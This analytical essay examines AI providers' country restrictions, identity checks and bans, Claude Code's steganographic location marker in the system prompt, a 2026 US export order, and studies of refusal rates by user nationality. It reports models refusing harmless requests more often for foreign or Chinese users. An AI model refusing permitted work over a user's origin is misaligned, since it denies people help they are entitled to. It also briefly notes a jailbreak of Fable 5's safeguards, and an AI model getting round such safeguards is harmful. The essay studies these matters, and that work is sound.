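Claude.ai opened to the public on 11 July 2023 in the United States and Britain only, according to Yuan Xinyue's *Claude封号简史* (2026), a history of Claude bans on the Chinese site Huxiu. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries* reported that Anthropic extended it to 95 countries a few months later. Canada was not among them, although Canadians could already use ChatGPT. So a country's absence from the list has never been a reliable sign that Anthropic distrusts the people there.

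According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, the list now leaves out China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen. These exclusions go beyond US embargoes, since the United States has no general embargo on China, Afghanistan or Yemen and has relaxed its sanctions on Syria, where GitHub has reopened its paid features. In 2025 Anthropic attributed the restrictions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" but didn't say which reasons applied to which countries, so a student in Yemen can't tell which of them applies to her.

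Ukraine is on the list except for Crimea and the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions, as Life.ru's *Anthropic исключила Крым и новые регионы РФ из зоны доступа* (2026) reported. GitHub's appeal form named only Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk. Russia claimed to annex the four regions other than Crimea in 2022 but did not control all of their territory. The exception covers whole regions, so read literally, it also bars Ukrainians living in the parts that Ukraine kept.

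According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, new users must supply a phone number that isn't a landline or an internet phone number, and they can't change it later. Anthropic promises to use the number only for account verification. If it does, the phone prefix is checked once at sign-up and doesn't add to later suspicion about where someone lives. Users must still be in a listed place after sign-up, so a New Zealander on a week's business trip to Shanghai doesn't meet this requirement that week.

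### Companies with owners in unsupported regions

By September 2025 Anthropic had noticed that companies from unsupported regions were getting access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. It responded with the ownership test, which set the limit at 50%. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described this as the first public move by a major US AI company to block customers because of foreign ownership, and estimated the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions.

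Anthropic argued that a state could force a company to hand over data, and that the company would find this pressure hard to resist wherever it operates and whatever its staff want. It also argued that such companies could use distillation to build their own models and compete with American and allied technology companies. The argument about state pressure fits China much better than Yemen, whose divided government could hardly force a subsidiary in Dublin to do anything, but the ownership test treats both countries the same.

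The test also counts indirect ownership, and how to measure that is open to dispute. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding firm in Singapore, which owns 60% of a start-up in Dublin. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the start-up, which is under the limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding firm, which controls the start-up, so the start-up fails if the test follows the chain of control. That reading better fits Anthropic's stated concern. Under it, the start-up's programmers would lose Claude at work even though no one had misjudged them and they may never have heard of the Chinese shareholder.

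### Identity checks from April 2026

Anthropic began introducing identity checks through Persona in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). It accepts original passports, driving licences and identity cards from most countries, but not copies, digital IDs or temporary paper documents. Refusing temporary paper documents is likely to affect recent migrants in particular, since some countries issue a paper permit first and a plastic card months later.

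Users can't easily tell what triggers an identity check. Anthropic's help page mentions access to certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, and other safety and compliance measures. EconoTimes adds access from an unsupported region and unauthorised resale. The privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026 allows checks on the Free, Pro and Max plans but not on business subscriptions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. The policy doesn't explain what triggers them either.

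Techzine suspected that Anthropic wanted the identity checks so that it could bring back its two strongest models. Anthropic had disabled the models worldwide in June after the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). The checks began about two months before the order, so it can't explain why they started, but it may explain why Anthropic added them to its privacy policy.

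In August 2026, the help page made two promises about these documents that don't quite agree. It said Anthropic would use them only to confirm who a person is, but it also allowed their use "to meet our legal and safety obligations." Under the second promise, Anthropic could arguably treat the country that issued a user's passport as evidence of where she lives, which the first would rule out. Users can't tell which promise applies to them.

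### The policy in force from 12 November 2026

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a new Usage Policy, to take effect on 12 November. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules and also clarifies the company's regional policy. A month later, Russian media reported a new ban on employees of Russian companies. Meduza compared the May and November copies of the Supported Regions page and found them identical.

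Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) presented the policy as a tightening, but noted that Anthropic called it a clarification in its documents. It also reported that Anthropic linked the stricter approach to its planned stock-market listing and the need to remove revenue from customers who break the regional rules. If that is right, the rule stayed the same between May and November, but Anthropic had a new financial reason to enforce it.

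The restrictions cover Claude.ai, Claude Code, the developer API, and the models that cloud platforms and resellers provide. They are broader than the ownership test of September 2025, at least as that announcement described it. The announcement referred to companies owned by other companies. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the 2026 policy applies to any entity incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, and to any entity that people or organisations there majority-own or control.

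Anthropic's ownership rule now takes individual owners into account, but news reports differ on which owners count. EconoTimes wrote of people "there", meaning in the unsupported region, while Meduza wrote of people "from" unsupported regions and Kommersant of control by Russian persons. If a Russian programmer moved to Lisbon and set up a one-woman consultancy, the rule as EconoTimes describes it would not bar her company, but the other two versions could. Which version is correct determines whether the rule is in effect a nationality rule for people who run small businesses.

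The rule's effect on employees is also uncertain. Meduza and Sputnik both reported that it covers the staff of barred companies wherever they are. A Spaniard in Madrid who works for a Chinese carmaker therefore can't use Claude in her job. It is less clear whether she may keep a private subscription for her evening classes, but Anthropic's argument about pressure on companies gives little reason to refuse her one.

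### Bans after verification

Early in October 2026, users complained that Anthropic was closing accounts over VPN use. Jin (2026) reported in *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* that the bans had reached users in Russia and that the company had announced no change of policy. Anthropic's region rules excluded people in Russia however they connected. The complaints at the end of the month came instead from Russians who had left the country.

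Meduza collected user reports of account problems from Reddit, X and Telegram, and Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied them. A Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa wrote that he used the paid version of Claude for work and personal purposes. He said Anthropic charged him for his subscription and two days later closed his account, without explanation, as soon as he uploaded his Russian passport. New Zealand is on the list of supported countries. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems. Sputnik did not name either country as missing from the list. Another user reported that his appeal had failed and that he could only export his data.

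The user in Georgia published the letter he received from Anthropic's security team. It cited "a large number of signals associated with your account" that broke the Usage Policy and said staff had reviewed the system's findings, but it did not specify a violation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in its November version, says it covers how people use the products, and it lets the company suspend or terminate access on suspicion of a violation. So he could not tell from the letter whether Anthropic objected to something he had typed or to where it believed he lived.

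Holders of Chinese passports reported mixed results. Meduza found some who had passed the check. According to EconoTimes, one subscriber passed with a Chinese passport but later lost access. Another passed on 31 October but had their account closed after a second review on 12 November, while others kept using Claude after their checks. Some of those affected had paid for a year or longer, and some said the prompts had interrupted their programming work. Users also complained that they couldn't correct their choice of document type when asked for a second document, and that support pages kept redirecting them.

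Anthropic's published policy includes no nationality test. Its help page lists four reasons for a ban after verification: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, creating the account from an unsupported location, violating the terms of service, and being under 18. The company has not replied to the complaints, but it has said in general terms that verification is for security and compliance, Tech Times UK reported. As of 12 November, it had not released totals for checks or account closures.

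The reports fit several explanations. One is that Anthropic treats a Russian passport as proof of living in Russia unless the user shows otherwise. Meduza's account gives this some support, because users it cites said that people who had left Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere were banned. Russians in Georgia often have no permit because they can stay there for long periods without a visa. An immediate ban after an upload also looks automated, although the staff review mentioned in the letter could have happened before Anthropic asked for the document.

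Another possibility is that Anthropic looked at where users opened their accounts. Someone who signed up in Moscow in 2024 and emigrated to a supported country in 2025 would still lose her account for "account creation from an unsupported location", much as Slack's users lost theirs after visiting Iran. This would explain, without any nationality test, why Russian emigrants were banned and why some holders of Chinese passports passed. None of the users' reports establishes where they had signed up.

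A ban may also have nothing to do with location. Yuan describes a user in mainland China who had expected for more than a year to be banned because of his country. When he was banned, the stated reason was that the system had flagged him as under 18. People tend to explain a ban by the last thing they did or by what they already feared. Those whose checks went smoothly have little reason to post about them.

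If Anthropic does ban everyone with a Russian passport, its records might not show a problem. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 holders of Russian passports reach the identity check. The system selects people who already appear to be in Russia, so 8,000 of them really live there and 2,000 live in supported countries. Banning all of them gives a precision of 80%, which looks good, but the false positive rate is 100% because all 2,000 eligible people lose access. The better the earlier signals are at finding people in Russia, the better a passport rule will appear to work, even though it does nothing to separate emigrants from residents.

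### Whom the rules exclude, and whom enforcement catches

The published rules and the reported complaints concern different groups of people, and much of the public argument mixes them up. If a developer living in Shanghai loses his account, the detection is correct, though he may still have a grievance against the rule, which bars him however he behaves. The subscriber in New Zealand, if he has described himself accurately, is eligible under the rules, so a location-based ban would be a false positive.

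| Person (invented, except the first) | Eligible under the published rules? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a visa | Yes | His passport suggests Russia |
| Chinese student in Toronto | Yes | Her clock, card and passport may all suggest China |
| Russian owner of a small company in Lisbon | Herself yes, her company unclear | Enforcement may depend on her nationality |
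| Employee in Madrid of a company registered in China | No, at least at work | Her private account may go too |
| Resident of a Ukrainian-held town in the Kherson region | No, read literally | The exception may be wider than Anthropic intended |
| Developer living in Shanghai | No | The rule itself bars him |

The Toronto student's case is plausible. Yuan reports that Claude recently gained an interface in simplified and traditional Chinese, that its payment page offers the Chinese card network UnionPay, and that the billing menu includes China. Chinese-speaking users in supported countries have obvious reasons to use these options. Because Anthropic accepts such payments, some eligible accounts will normally have a Chinese card or billing address, which makes either one weaker evidence that the customer is in China.

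Each group needs its own count, as with the invented country B. Outsiders could make both counts if a company published account closures by the country that issued the identity document and by country of residence.

### The hidden marker in Claude Code

The clearest evidence of Anthropic using location signals comes from its own software. In mid-2026 a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 reported that Claude Code contained an undisclosed check, and The Decoder described how it worked. The check ran only if the user had an active proxy, meaning that requests went through an intermediate server. It then looked for these signs:

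- a system clock set to the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone
- a Chinese domain in the proxy's address
- a link between the proxy and a Chinese AI laboratory

Claude Code hid the result in the system prompt, the background instructions it sends whenever it contacts the model, instead of sending it as labelled data. The prompt includes a sentence giving the date, and the software used a different date format and a slightly different apostrophe in that sentence depending on what it had found. Two date formats and two apostrophes, for example, can encode four different results. The sentence still looked ordinary to a person, but Anthropic could read the result from it. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking text is called steganography.

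The programmers had also scrambled the code for the check so that a simple text search would not find it, and the release notes did not mention the check. The Reddit user traced the check to the version released on 2 April 2026. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, dated the experiment to March.

The time-zone test checked for the names "Shanghai" and "Urumqi", so it would not match a user in Singapore, Taipei or Perth whose computer had the local setting, even though those cities share Shanghai's clock time. A visitor whose computer was still set to Chinese time would match only if she also used a proxy. Many office workers use one because their employer routes all traffic through it. A Chinese engineer on a short posting to a German firm could therefore meet both conditions without trying to conceal anything.

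The proxy test could also flag the wrong users. A company in Malaysia might rent its servers from a Chinese cloud provider. A university group that compares Chinese and American models might send all its requests through one service whose address belongs to a Chinese laboratory. Neither group would be in China or Chinese-owned, and neither would necessarily be training a model on Claude's outputs.

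How often the marker was wrong depends on what Anthropic wanted it to find. It may have been precise at finding people who broke the region rule, since most people with a clock set to Shanghai time and a proxy are probably in China. But Anthropic's stated targets were resellers and distillation, and the marker was probably much less precise at finding those. A programmer in Chengdu writing a phone app breaks the region rule, but he isn't reselling access or training a rival model, and there must be far more people like him than distillers.

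It is also unclear what happened to marked accounts, which Shihipar's statement, as The Decoder quoted it, did not mention. If Anthropic used the marker only to study groups of accounts, the harm to an individual may have been slight. If it counted towards a ban, users marked by mistake had no way to correct it, because they didn't know their clock was being used as evidence. The person who discovered the marker also objected to the secrecy, calling it "a fundamental violation of user trust" in a tool that can read users' files and run commands on their computers.

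Shihipar wrote that Anthropic removed the marker because the team had since introduced stronger protections, and that it had been meaning to do so for a while. The Decoder attributed the withdrawal to outrage on social media. Both accounts could be true, but the code was still in place when someone outside the company found it, and Anthropic removed it within days of the publicity. The stronger protections have not received the same public scrutiny, so outsiders can't tell whether they make fewer mistakes about innocent users.

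### Anthropic's case for strict enforcement

The best argument for the company is that individual abusive accounts can look ordinary. The figures in its February 2026 report on distillation imply an average of

$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000}{24{,}000} \approx 670 \text{ exchanges per account}$$

A busy programmer could easily reach that average. Some accounts must have sent far more than others, but a limit strict enough to stop the typical account would also have stopped many of Anthropic's best customers. A provider in that position has good reason to check who its users are, for example through an identity document, as well as to look for suspicious behaviour.

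This supports checking identities more clearly than it supports judging people by country. An identity check makes mass sign-ups harder because each account needs a real document and a matching face, and a Russian passport works as well for this as a French one. Banning accounts because of the issuing country helps keep out people who live in Russia, which is the purpose of the region rule, but it does little to stop a reseller who can recruit people with documents from anywhere.

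Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to Yuan, and the 24,000 distillation accounts equal about 0.2% of that. The comparison is rough, because the campaigns may have begun earlier and Anthropic later accused Alibaba as well. Even so, it is hard to justify the burden of checks on ordinary users by pointing to the three laboratories alone.

Anthropic's September 2025 announcement described barred firms gaining access through subsidiaries abroad. Location checks on individual users are of little help in detecting these subsidiaries. A subsidiary in Singapore can have local staff, local phones and a local bank account, and all its location signals will correctly point to Singapore. Ownership records are needed to discover that a barred firm owns it. The consumer identity checks don't apply to business subscriptions, so they would miss it too unless its employees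 used personal accounts for work.

Yuan reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, about 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom the company later found to have broken its Usage Policy or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. Investors would reasonably want to know that this income might disappear, and a company preparing to sell shares has an incentive to find and remove such customers quickly.

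However, the figure covers every kind of violation, including fraud by users in supported countries, so it doesn't show how much abuse came from unsupported ones. Yuan thinks that Chinese users contributed a considerable part but offers no estimate. The total also depends on Anthropic's decisions about who broke the rules. If Anthropic wrongly recorded an eligible subscriber as a violator before compiling the figure, the 5% to 7% includes the fees she paid in those nine months.

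## OpenAI's and Google's country rules, and the US order on Claude Fable 5

OpenAI serves some countries that Anthropic excludes. It publishes a list of places where developers may use its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to its models. As of June 2026, the list leaves out China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela. But it includes Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen, which Anthropic doesn't serve, although both companies face the same US sanctions. Neither company explains why it excludes any particular country.

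Kazakhstan is on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but its neighbours Russia and China are not. A developer in Almaty may use the API, but OpenAI also forbids "offering access" to its services in unlisted places. If her app has customers in Russia, she breaks the rule even when every request reaches OpenAI from a server in Kazakhstan. To comply, she has to guess where her customers are, and she will probably use the same IP address tables that misplace travellers and VPN users.

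OpenAI did not always enforce this list strictly against developers. In June 2024 it warned users in China and elsewhere by email that it would begin blocking API traffic from unlisted places on 9 July. Two weeks is short notice for a company whose product depends on OpenAI's model, but GitHub gave its users in Crimea no notice.

### Travel, payment cards and threat reports

OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that customers may have trouble logging in while they travel in an unlisted country, and that the error can persist after they return home. Someone who used her laptop in Minsk may still see the unsupported-country message in Warsaw. OpenAI advises clearing the browser's cookies or trying another browser. Slack also penalized users for past trips, but an OpenAI user can delete a cookie herself, without an appeal or proof of address.

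OpenAI's payment rule is harsher because it blocks customers who pay with a method from an unlisted country, even if they are in a listed one. An emigrant from Russia who has only her old bank card is blocked until she opens an account in her new country, which recent arrivals often find difficult.

OpenAI also closes accounts for abuse, and its public threat reports often link those accounts to a country. In the June 2025 report, it judged that four of the ten cases it described probably originated in China. This helps show who runs such operations, but it doesn't give the rate of abuse among Chinese users. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and a case may involve only a handful of accounts. The number of Chinese users is also hard to know, because people in China have to disguise their location to use ChatGPT. A risk score that learned from these reports to distrust Chinese-looking accounts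 would mostly flag people who were disguising their location for ordinary reasons.

### OpenAI's check on organisations

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves before using some of its advanced models, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires a physical government document from a supported country, and sometimes a selfie. A Russian passport therefore appears to fail this check wherever its holder lives.

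However, OpenAI accepts residence permits and work authorisation cards as well as passports, so the Russian engineer in Portugal can show a Portuguese permit instead. This removes much of the unfairness for settled migrants, but it doesn't help Russians who stay in Georgia without a permit.

Few applicants could have worked this out when the check was new. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether a Russian document disqualified its holder regardless of location. Another user found that Persona, which runs the checks for both OpenAI and Anthropic, listed the Russian internal passport among the documents it could handle. But OpenAI may not accept every country whose documents Persona can read, and the thread ended without an official answer.

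A wrong rejection by OpenAI's check harms a user less than a ban, because an organisation that fails keeps the access it already had and loses only the models that require the check. But OpenAI won't manually override a result or give details of a decision. In another thread, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a user said his check had locked because of a language mismatch. He had his documents ready but learned that he could not try again. OpenAI now says that some checks may offer a retry or an appeal.

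Each person can verify only one account or organisation. The limit hinders resellers in any country, but it also stops an honest founder from verifying two companies.

### How Google decides where a user is

Google offers its Gemini models through a consumer app and an API, each with its own list of supported places. Mainland China and Russia have been on neither list. A developer who calls the API from an unlisted place gets an unsupported-location error. Google has pointed such developers to the version of Gemini on its cloud platform, so developers in a country missing from one list may still be able to use the model.

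Google also links each account to a country under its terms of service. For a new account, this is the country where the user signed up, and for an account at least a year old, it is the country from which the user usually connects. A week in Shanghai won't change the country, but someone who moves may wait about a year for Google to update it unless she requests a correction. The country mainly determines which version of the terms applies, and how much it affects access to Gemini is less clear.

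A system that judges location by the current connection makes mistakes about travellers, while one that uses the past year makes mistakes about recent emigrants. Requiring both to indicate a supported country would inconvenience both groups. Accepting either would wrongly block fewer people but admit more users from unsupported places.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government went much further than any of these companies. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards against use in hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of these safeguards.

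Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

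Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and disabled both models for everyone that night. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Americans lost access too, although the order did not target them.

The danger may have been smaller than the government thought. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office in charge of export controls, defended the order as based on the government's own evaluation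 of the risks. He acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed it, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the government had this power. Export law covers the release of technology to foreigners, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its code or weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating an answer as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". The government's best reply is probably that foreign rivals could use the answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

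The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for applying rules about military intelligence in particular countries to every foreign person. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order, which treated its employees in Canada, a close US ally, the same way as people in Moscow.

### Whom the order covered

Anthropic described the order as barring all "foreign nationals", but the legal term in the letter, "foreign person", is narrower. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, the usual controls on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States don't apply to permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum. The order also covered exports to any destination, so read literally, it barred Americans abroad.

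| Person (invented) | Eligible under Anthropic's region rule? | Eligible under the June order, read literally? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | Yes | Yes |
| US citizen on holiday in Lisbon | Yes | No |
| Chinese citizen in Ohio with a green card | Yes | Yes |
| Iranian in Seattle with US asylum | Yes | Yes |
| French student in Boston on a visa | Yes | No |
| Canadian in Toronto | Yes | No |

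Internet addresses and most identity checks can't distinguish a French student from her American roommate. In most US states a driving licence doesn't show citizenship, and foreigners on visas can get one, as Gizmodo pointed out in *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*. Anthropic would have needed a US passport, a green card or asylum papers from every user, plus evidence that the person was in the US at the time.

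Suppose Anthropic had instead allowed anyone whose address, phone and card all pointed to the United States. If ten million users passed and 3% of them were on student or work visas, the company would have broken the order by giving 300,000 people access. A 97% success rate would look very good for a fraud filter, but under the order each person wrongly allowed in could bring a penalty.

According to Gizmodo, Anthropic published its new privacy policy, which added identity checks, on 8 June, four days before the order. That timing also undermines Techzine's theory that Anthropic added the checks to bring the models back. Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who had explained the hidden marker in Claude Code, denied any connection.

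### What a licence would have involved

Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) shows how much an applicant normally has to collect for a foreign employee or student:

- copies of the passport, visa and work authorisation
- every citizenship and permanent residency the person holds
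- a CV with schools, jobs, research and military service, explaining any gaps
- a description of exactly what the person will do with the technology
- the applicant's plan for keeping the technology from people who are not authorised to have it

BIS returns any application that lists more than one person, so a million users would need a million applications. Once BIS grants a licence, the holder must normally report every year on whether the person's immigration or employment status has changed. These requirements may be reasonable for an engineer who will work on a sensitive production line for years, but they are far out of proportion for a French student who wants help with her statistics homework. BIS might have designed a simpler process for chatbots if the controls had lasted.

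The ordinary rules are also more lenient toward migrants than the June order was. BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an Indian engineer who has settled permanently in Britain as British. The rules require a licence only if sending the technology to that country would require one. The June order removed this distinction between countries, so it required a licence for an engineer from Britain just as it did for one from Russia.

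### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, from the order, but only for Mythos 5. In the letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

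According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to find and repair security weaknesses, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help with standards for later models. None of these terms involves nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out.

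The change users noticed was a new classifier that Anthropic trained, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, and Anthropic passes those to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Innocent users still bear a burden, but it is much smaller for each person and now depends on what they ask, so it falls on a programmer in Ohio as much as on one in Toronto.

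### A nationality rule and a risk score

A service can compute a risk score from data it already has, such as addresses, payment details and request patterns, and an honest user can lower her score by behaving normally. Under the June order, the French student could do nothing to become eligible, and Anthropic could not make an exception for her even if it was certain she was harmless.

A nationality rule also requires proof from everyone, including the Americans it lets in, because a provider can't tell who is foreign until it has checked. With a risk score, most people never have to show a document. Sign-up for a cloud model normally involves an email address, an internet address and a form that doesn't ask for nationality, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. A provider that expected more such orders would have a reason to collect passports in advance, and it could later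 use that nationality data in a risk score.

These checks would do little to stop a determined intelligence service. R Street notes that an eligible American could ask the model a question and forward the answer to a foreigner. The service could also recruit a green card holder, much as resellers buy foreign phone numbers and cards. A score based on behaviour has at least some chance of flagging an account that asks for attack code all day.

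The exemption of 26 June was easier to apply because it named organisations. Anthropic only had to know which organisation an account belonged to, and employers already hold their staff's immigration papers. OpenAI did something similar that week, releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of customers approved at the government's request. Under such a list, a Canadian at an approved company gets access before an American who runs an unapproved two-person security firm, however good her record is.

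## Whether AI models and safety classifiers treat users differently by country

A user who has satisfied a provider's region rule and identity check may still get worse service because of where she comes from. The model may refuse her request, the provider may ban her account, or a safety classifier, which scores prompts and answers for harm, may flag her text. A refusal denies her a single answer, and she may never notice a flag, but people often take evidence of one of these outcomes as evidence of the others. Most research covers refusals, which anyone with access to a model can count.

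### Invented biographies in 2024

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the supposed user before each question and left the question unchanged. One biography described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist in Boston, and another described a Texan who had little schooling and repaired old cars. A third described Alexei, from a small Russian village, who also had little schooling and wrote in broken English. They counted any reply that picked none of the answers as a refusal.

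| Share of questions refused | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| US, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| US, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude was the only model that refused foreign users noticeably more often, and it did so only for those with little education. It declined to say which kind of bomb releases most of its energy as heat when the question came with the biography of a user named Alexei, but answered "nuclear" when there was no biography. It also refused to answer questions about anatomy and drugs for some Iranian and Russian users. These were harmless exam questions, so nearly all such refusals were false positives.

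Some of the refusals had nothing to do with suspicion. In one, Claude treated the user as ignorant, telling him that the terminology was outside his experience and that it "would not want to guess and possibly mislead" him. This is unfair in a different way from treating him as dangerous.

The 10.9% figure also combines country with poor English and little schooling. A separate test with biographies of doctoral students came closer to isolating country, with mixed results. On the misconception questions, Claude answered 78.2% correctly without a biography, 72.3% for an Iranian woman and 82.2% for a Chinese man. If Claude had penalised all countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, its accuracy should have fallen for the Chinese student too.

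### Country in the system prompt

Few real users introduce themselves as Alexei did, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies may exaggerate the effect. The model also doesn't receive the signals a service uses to guess a user's country, and it receives the guess only if the provider adds it to the prompt. The biographies are more like the personal details that a chatbot's memory feature keeps between conversations.

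Some products give the model the user's location, which Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, describe as a common way to make answers local. They gave five models a user profile naming one of 193 countries, followed by a question unrelated to place. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the user's location in 16% of its answers, and in almost none without a profile. Col and Chan did not measure refusals, but their results show that a single line about location can change an answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, even a profile that gave the location as "Unknown" made stray place names 12 to 72 times as common. A fair test should therefore compare profiles that name different countries, because a comparison with no profile also picks up the effect of having a profile.

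*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 recent models treat users from different countries. Half the models came from American developers and half from Chinese ones, and they included Claude Sonnet 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The user's country appeared only in a labelled line of the system prompt (the model's background instructions), while the request named the nationality of another person or group, the target. Most requests asked for help in gaining power or taking it from the target. The control set had 192 requests that shifted no power but that a cautious assistant might still decline, such as requests for dark fiction or an explanation of how a type of scam works.

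Models refused users from China more often than users from the United States, even in the control set. The odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 1.37 times as high, with a 95% interval of 1.23 to 1.52. At that ratio, a model that refuses users from the United States 20% of the time would refuse users from China about 25.5% of the time. The average gap across all requests is probably smaller, since many requests get the same response whoever asks.

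This result is easy to miss because Martorell and colleagues also report no detectable nationality bias in the control set. Their main comparison swapped both countries at once, setting a Chinese user with an American target against an American user with a Chinese target. Models refused more when the user was Chinese and also when the target was Chinese, each by a factor of 1.37, so the two effects cancelled out. They mention this briefly in their main results but give the size of each effect only in an appendix.

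The models treated users from 21 countries closely aligned with China much like users from China. Anthropic doesn't serve eight of these countries, including Russia, Iran and Cuba. As a group, the 21 countries are poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than the US-aligned countries, so the experiment can't show which of these traits the models react to.

### Does the 2024 gap persist?

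Current models still show a gap by stated country, but the large gap found in 2024 has not been properly retested. Claude 3 Opus had an odds ratio of about 3.9 between less educated foreigners and less educated Americans, and about 1.1 between highly educated foreigners and highly educated Americans. The odds ratio of 1.37 in PowerBench falls between these, though it comes from borderline requests instead of exam questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their paper in conference proceedings in March 2026, which makes the findings look newer than they are.

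The PowerBench figure is an average over 24 models with very different refusal rates. On the original requests, which named no nationalities, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 1.3% and Grok 4.3 refused 35.2%. A model that almost never refuses can't have a large gap in percentage points, whatever its odds ratio. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which lowered refusals on average in a preliminary test of eight models, and they don't know whether reasoning would change the gap.

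Other recent experiments don't settle the question. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 2,700 user profiles that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education, but not in country. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) did include a nationality. In that study, Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, refused a self-described Singaporean man 1.8 percentage points less often than a white man, and a Black man 7.5 points more often. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals counted were outright policy refusals. In most of the others the model evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, so the result is stronger evidence of unhelpfulness than of suspicion.

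Two similar-looking kinds of experiment vary the nationality of someone other than the user. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models refused harmful requests more often when they targeted certain nationalities, which for GPT-4o were Chinese and Iranian. This protects Chinese people from abuse without burdening Chinese users. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) told models to play a person of a given nationality and found that Llama 3.2 refused more often when the country was North Korea or Saudi Arabia.

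Many bias tests can also miss refusals, because standard preprocessing deletes them before scoring. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, while Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none. A test that used this preprocessing would have missed Llama 3.1's gap entirely.

### Refusals by language

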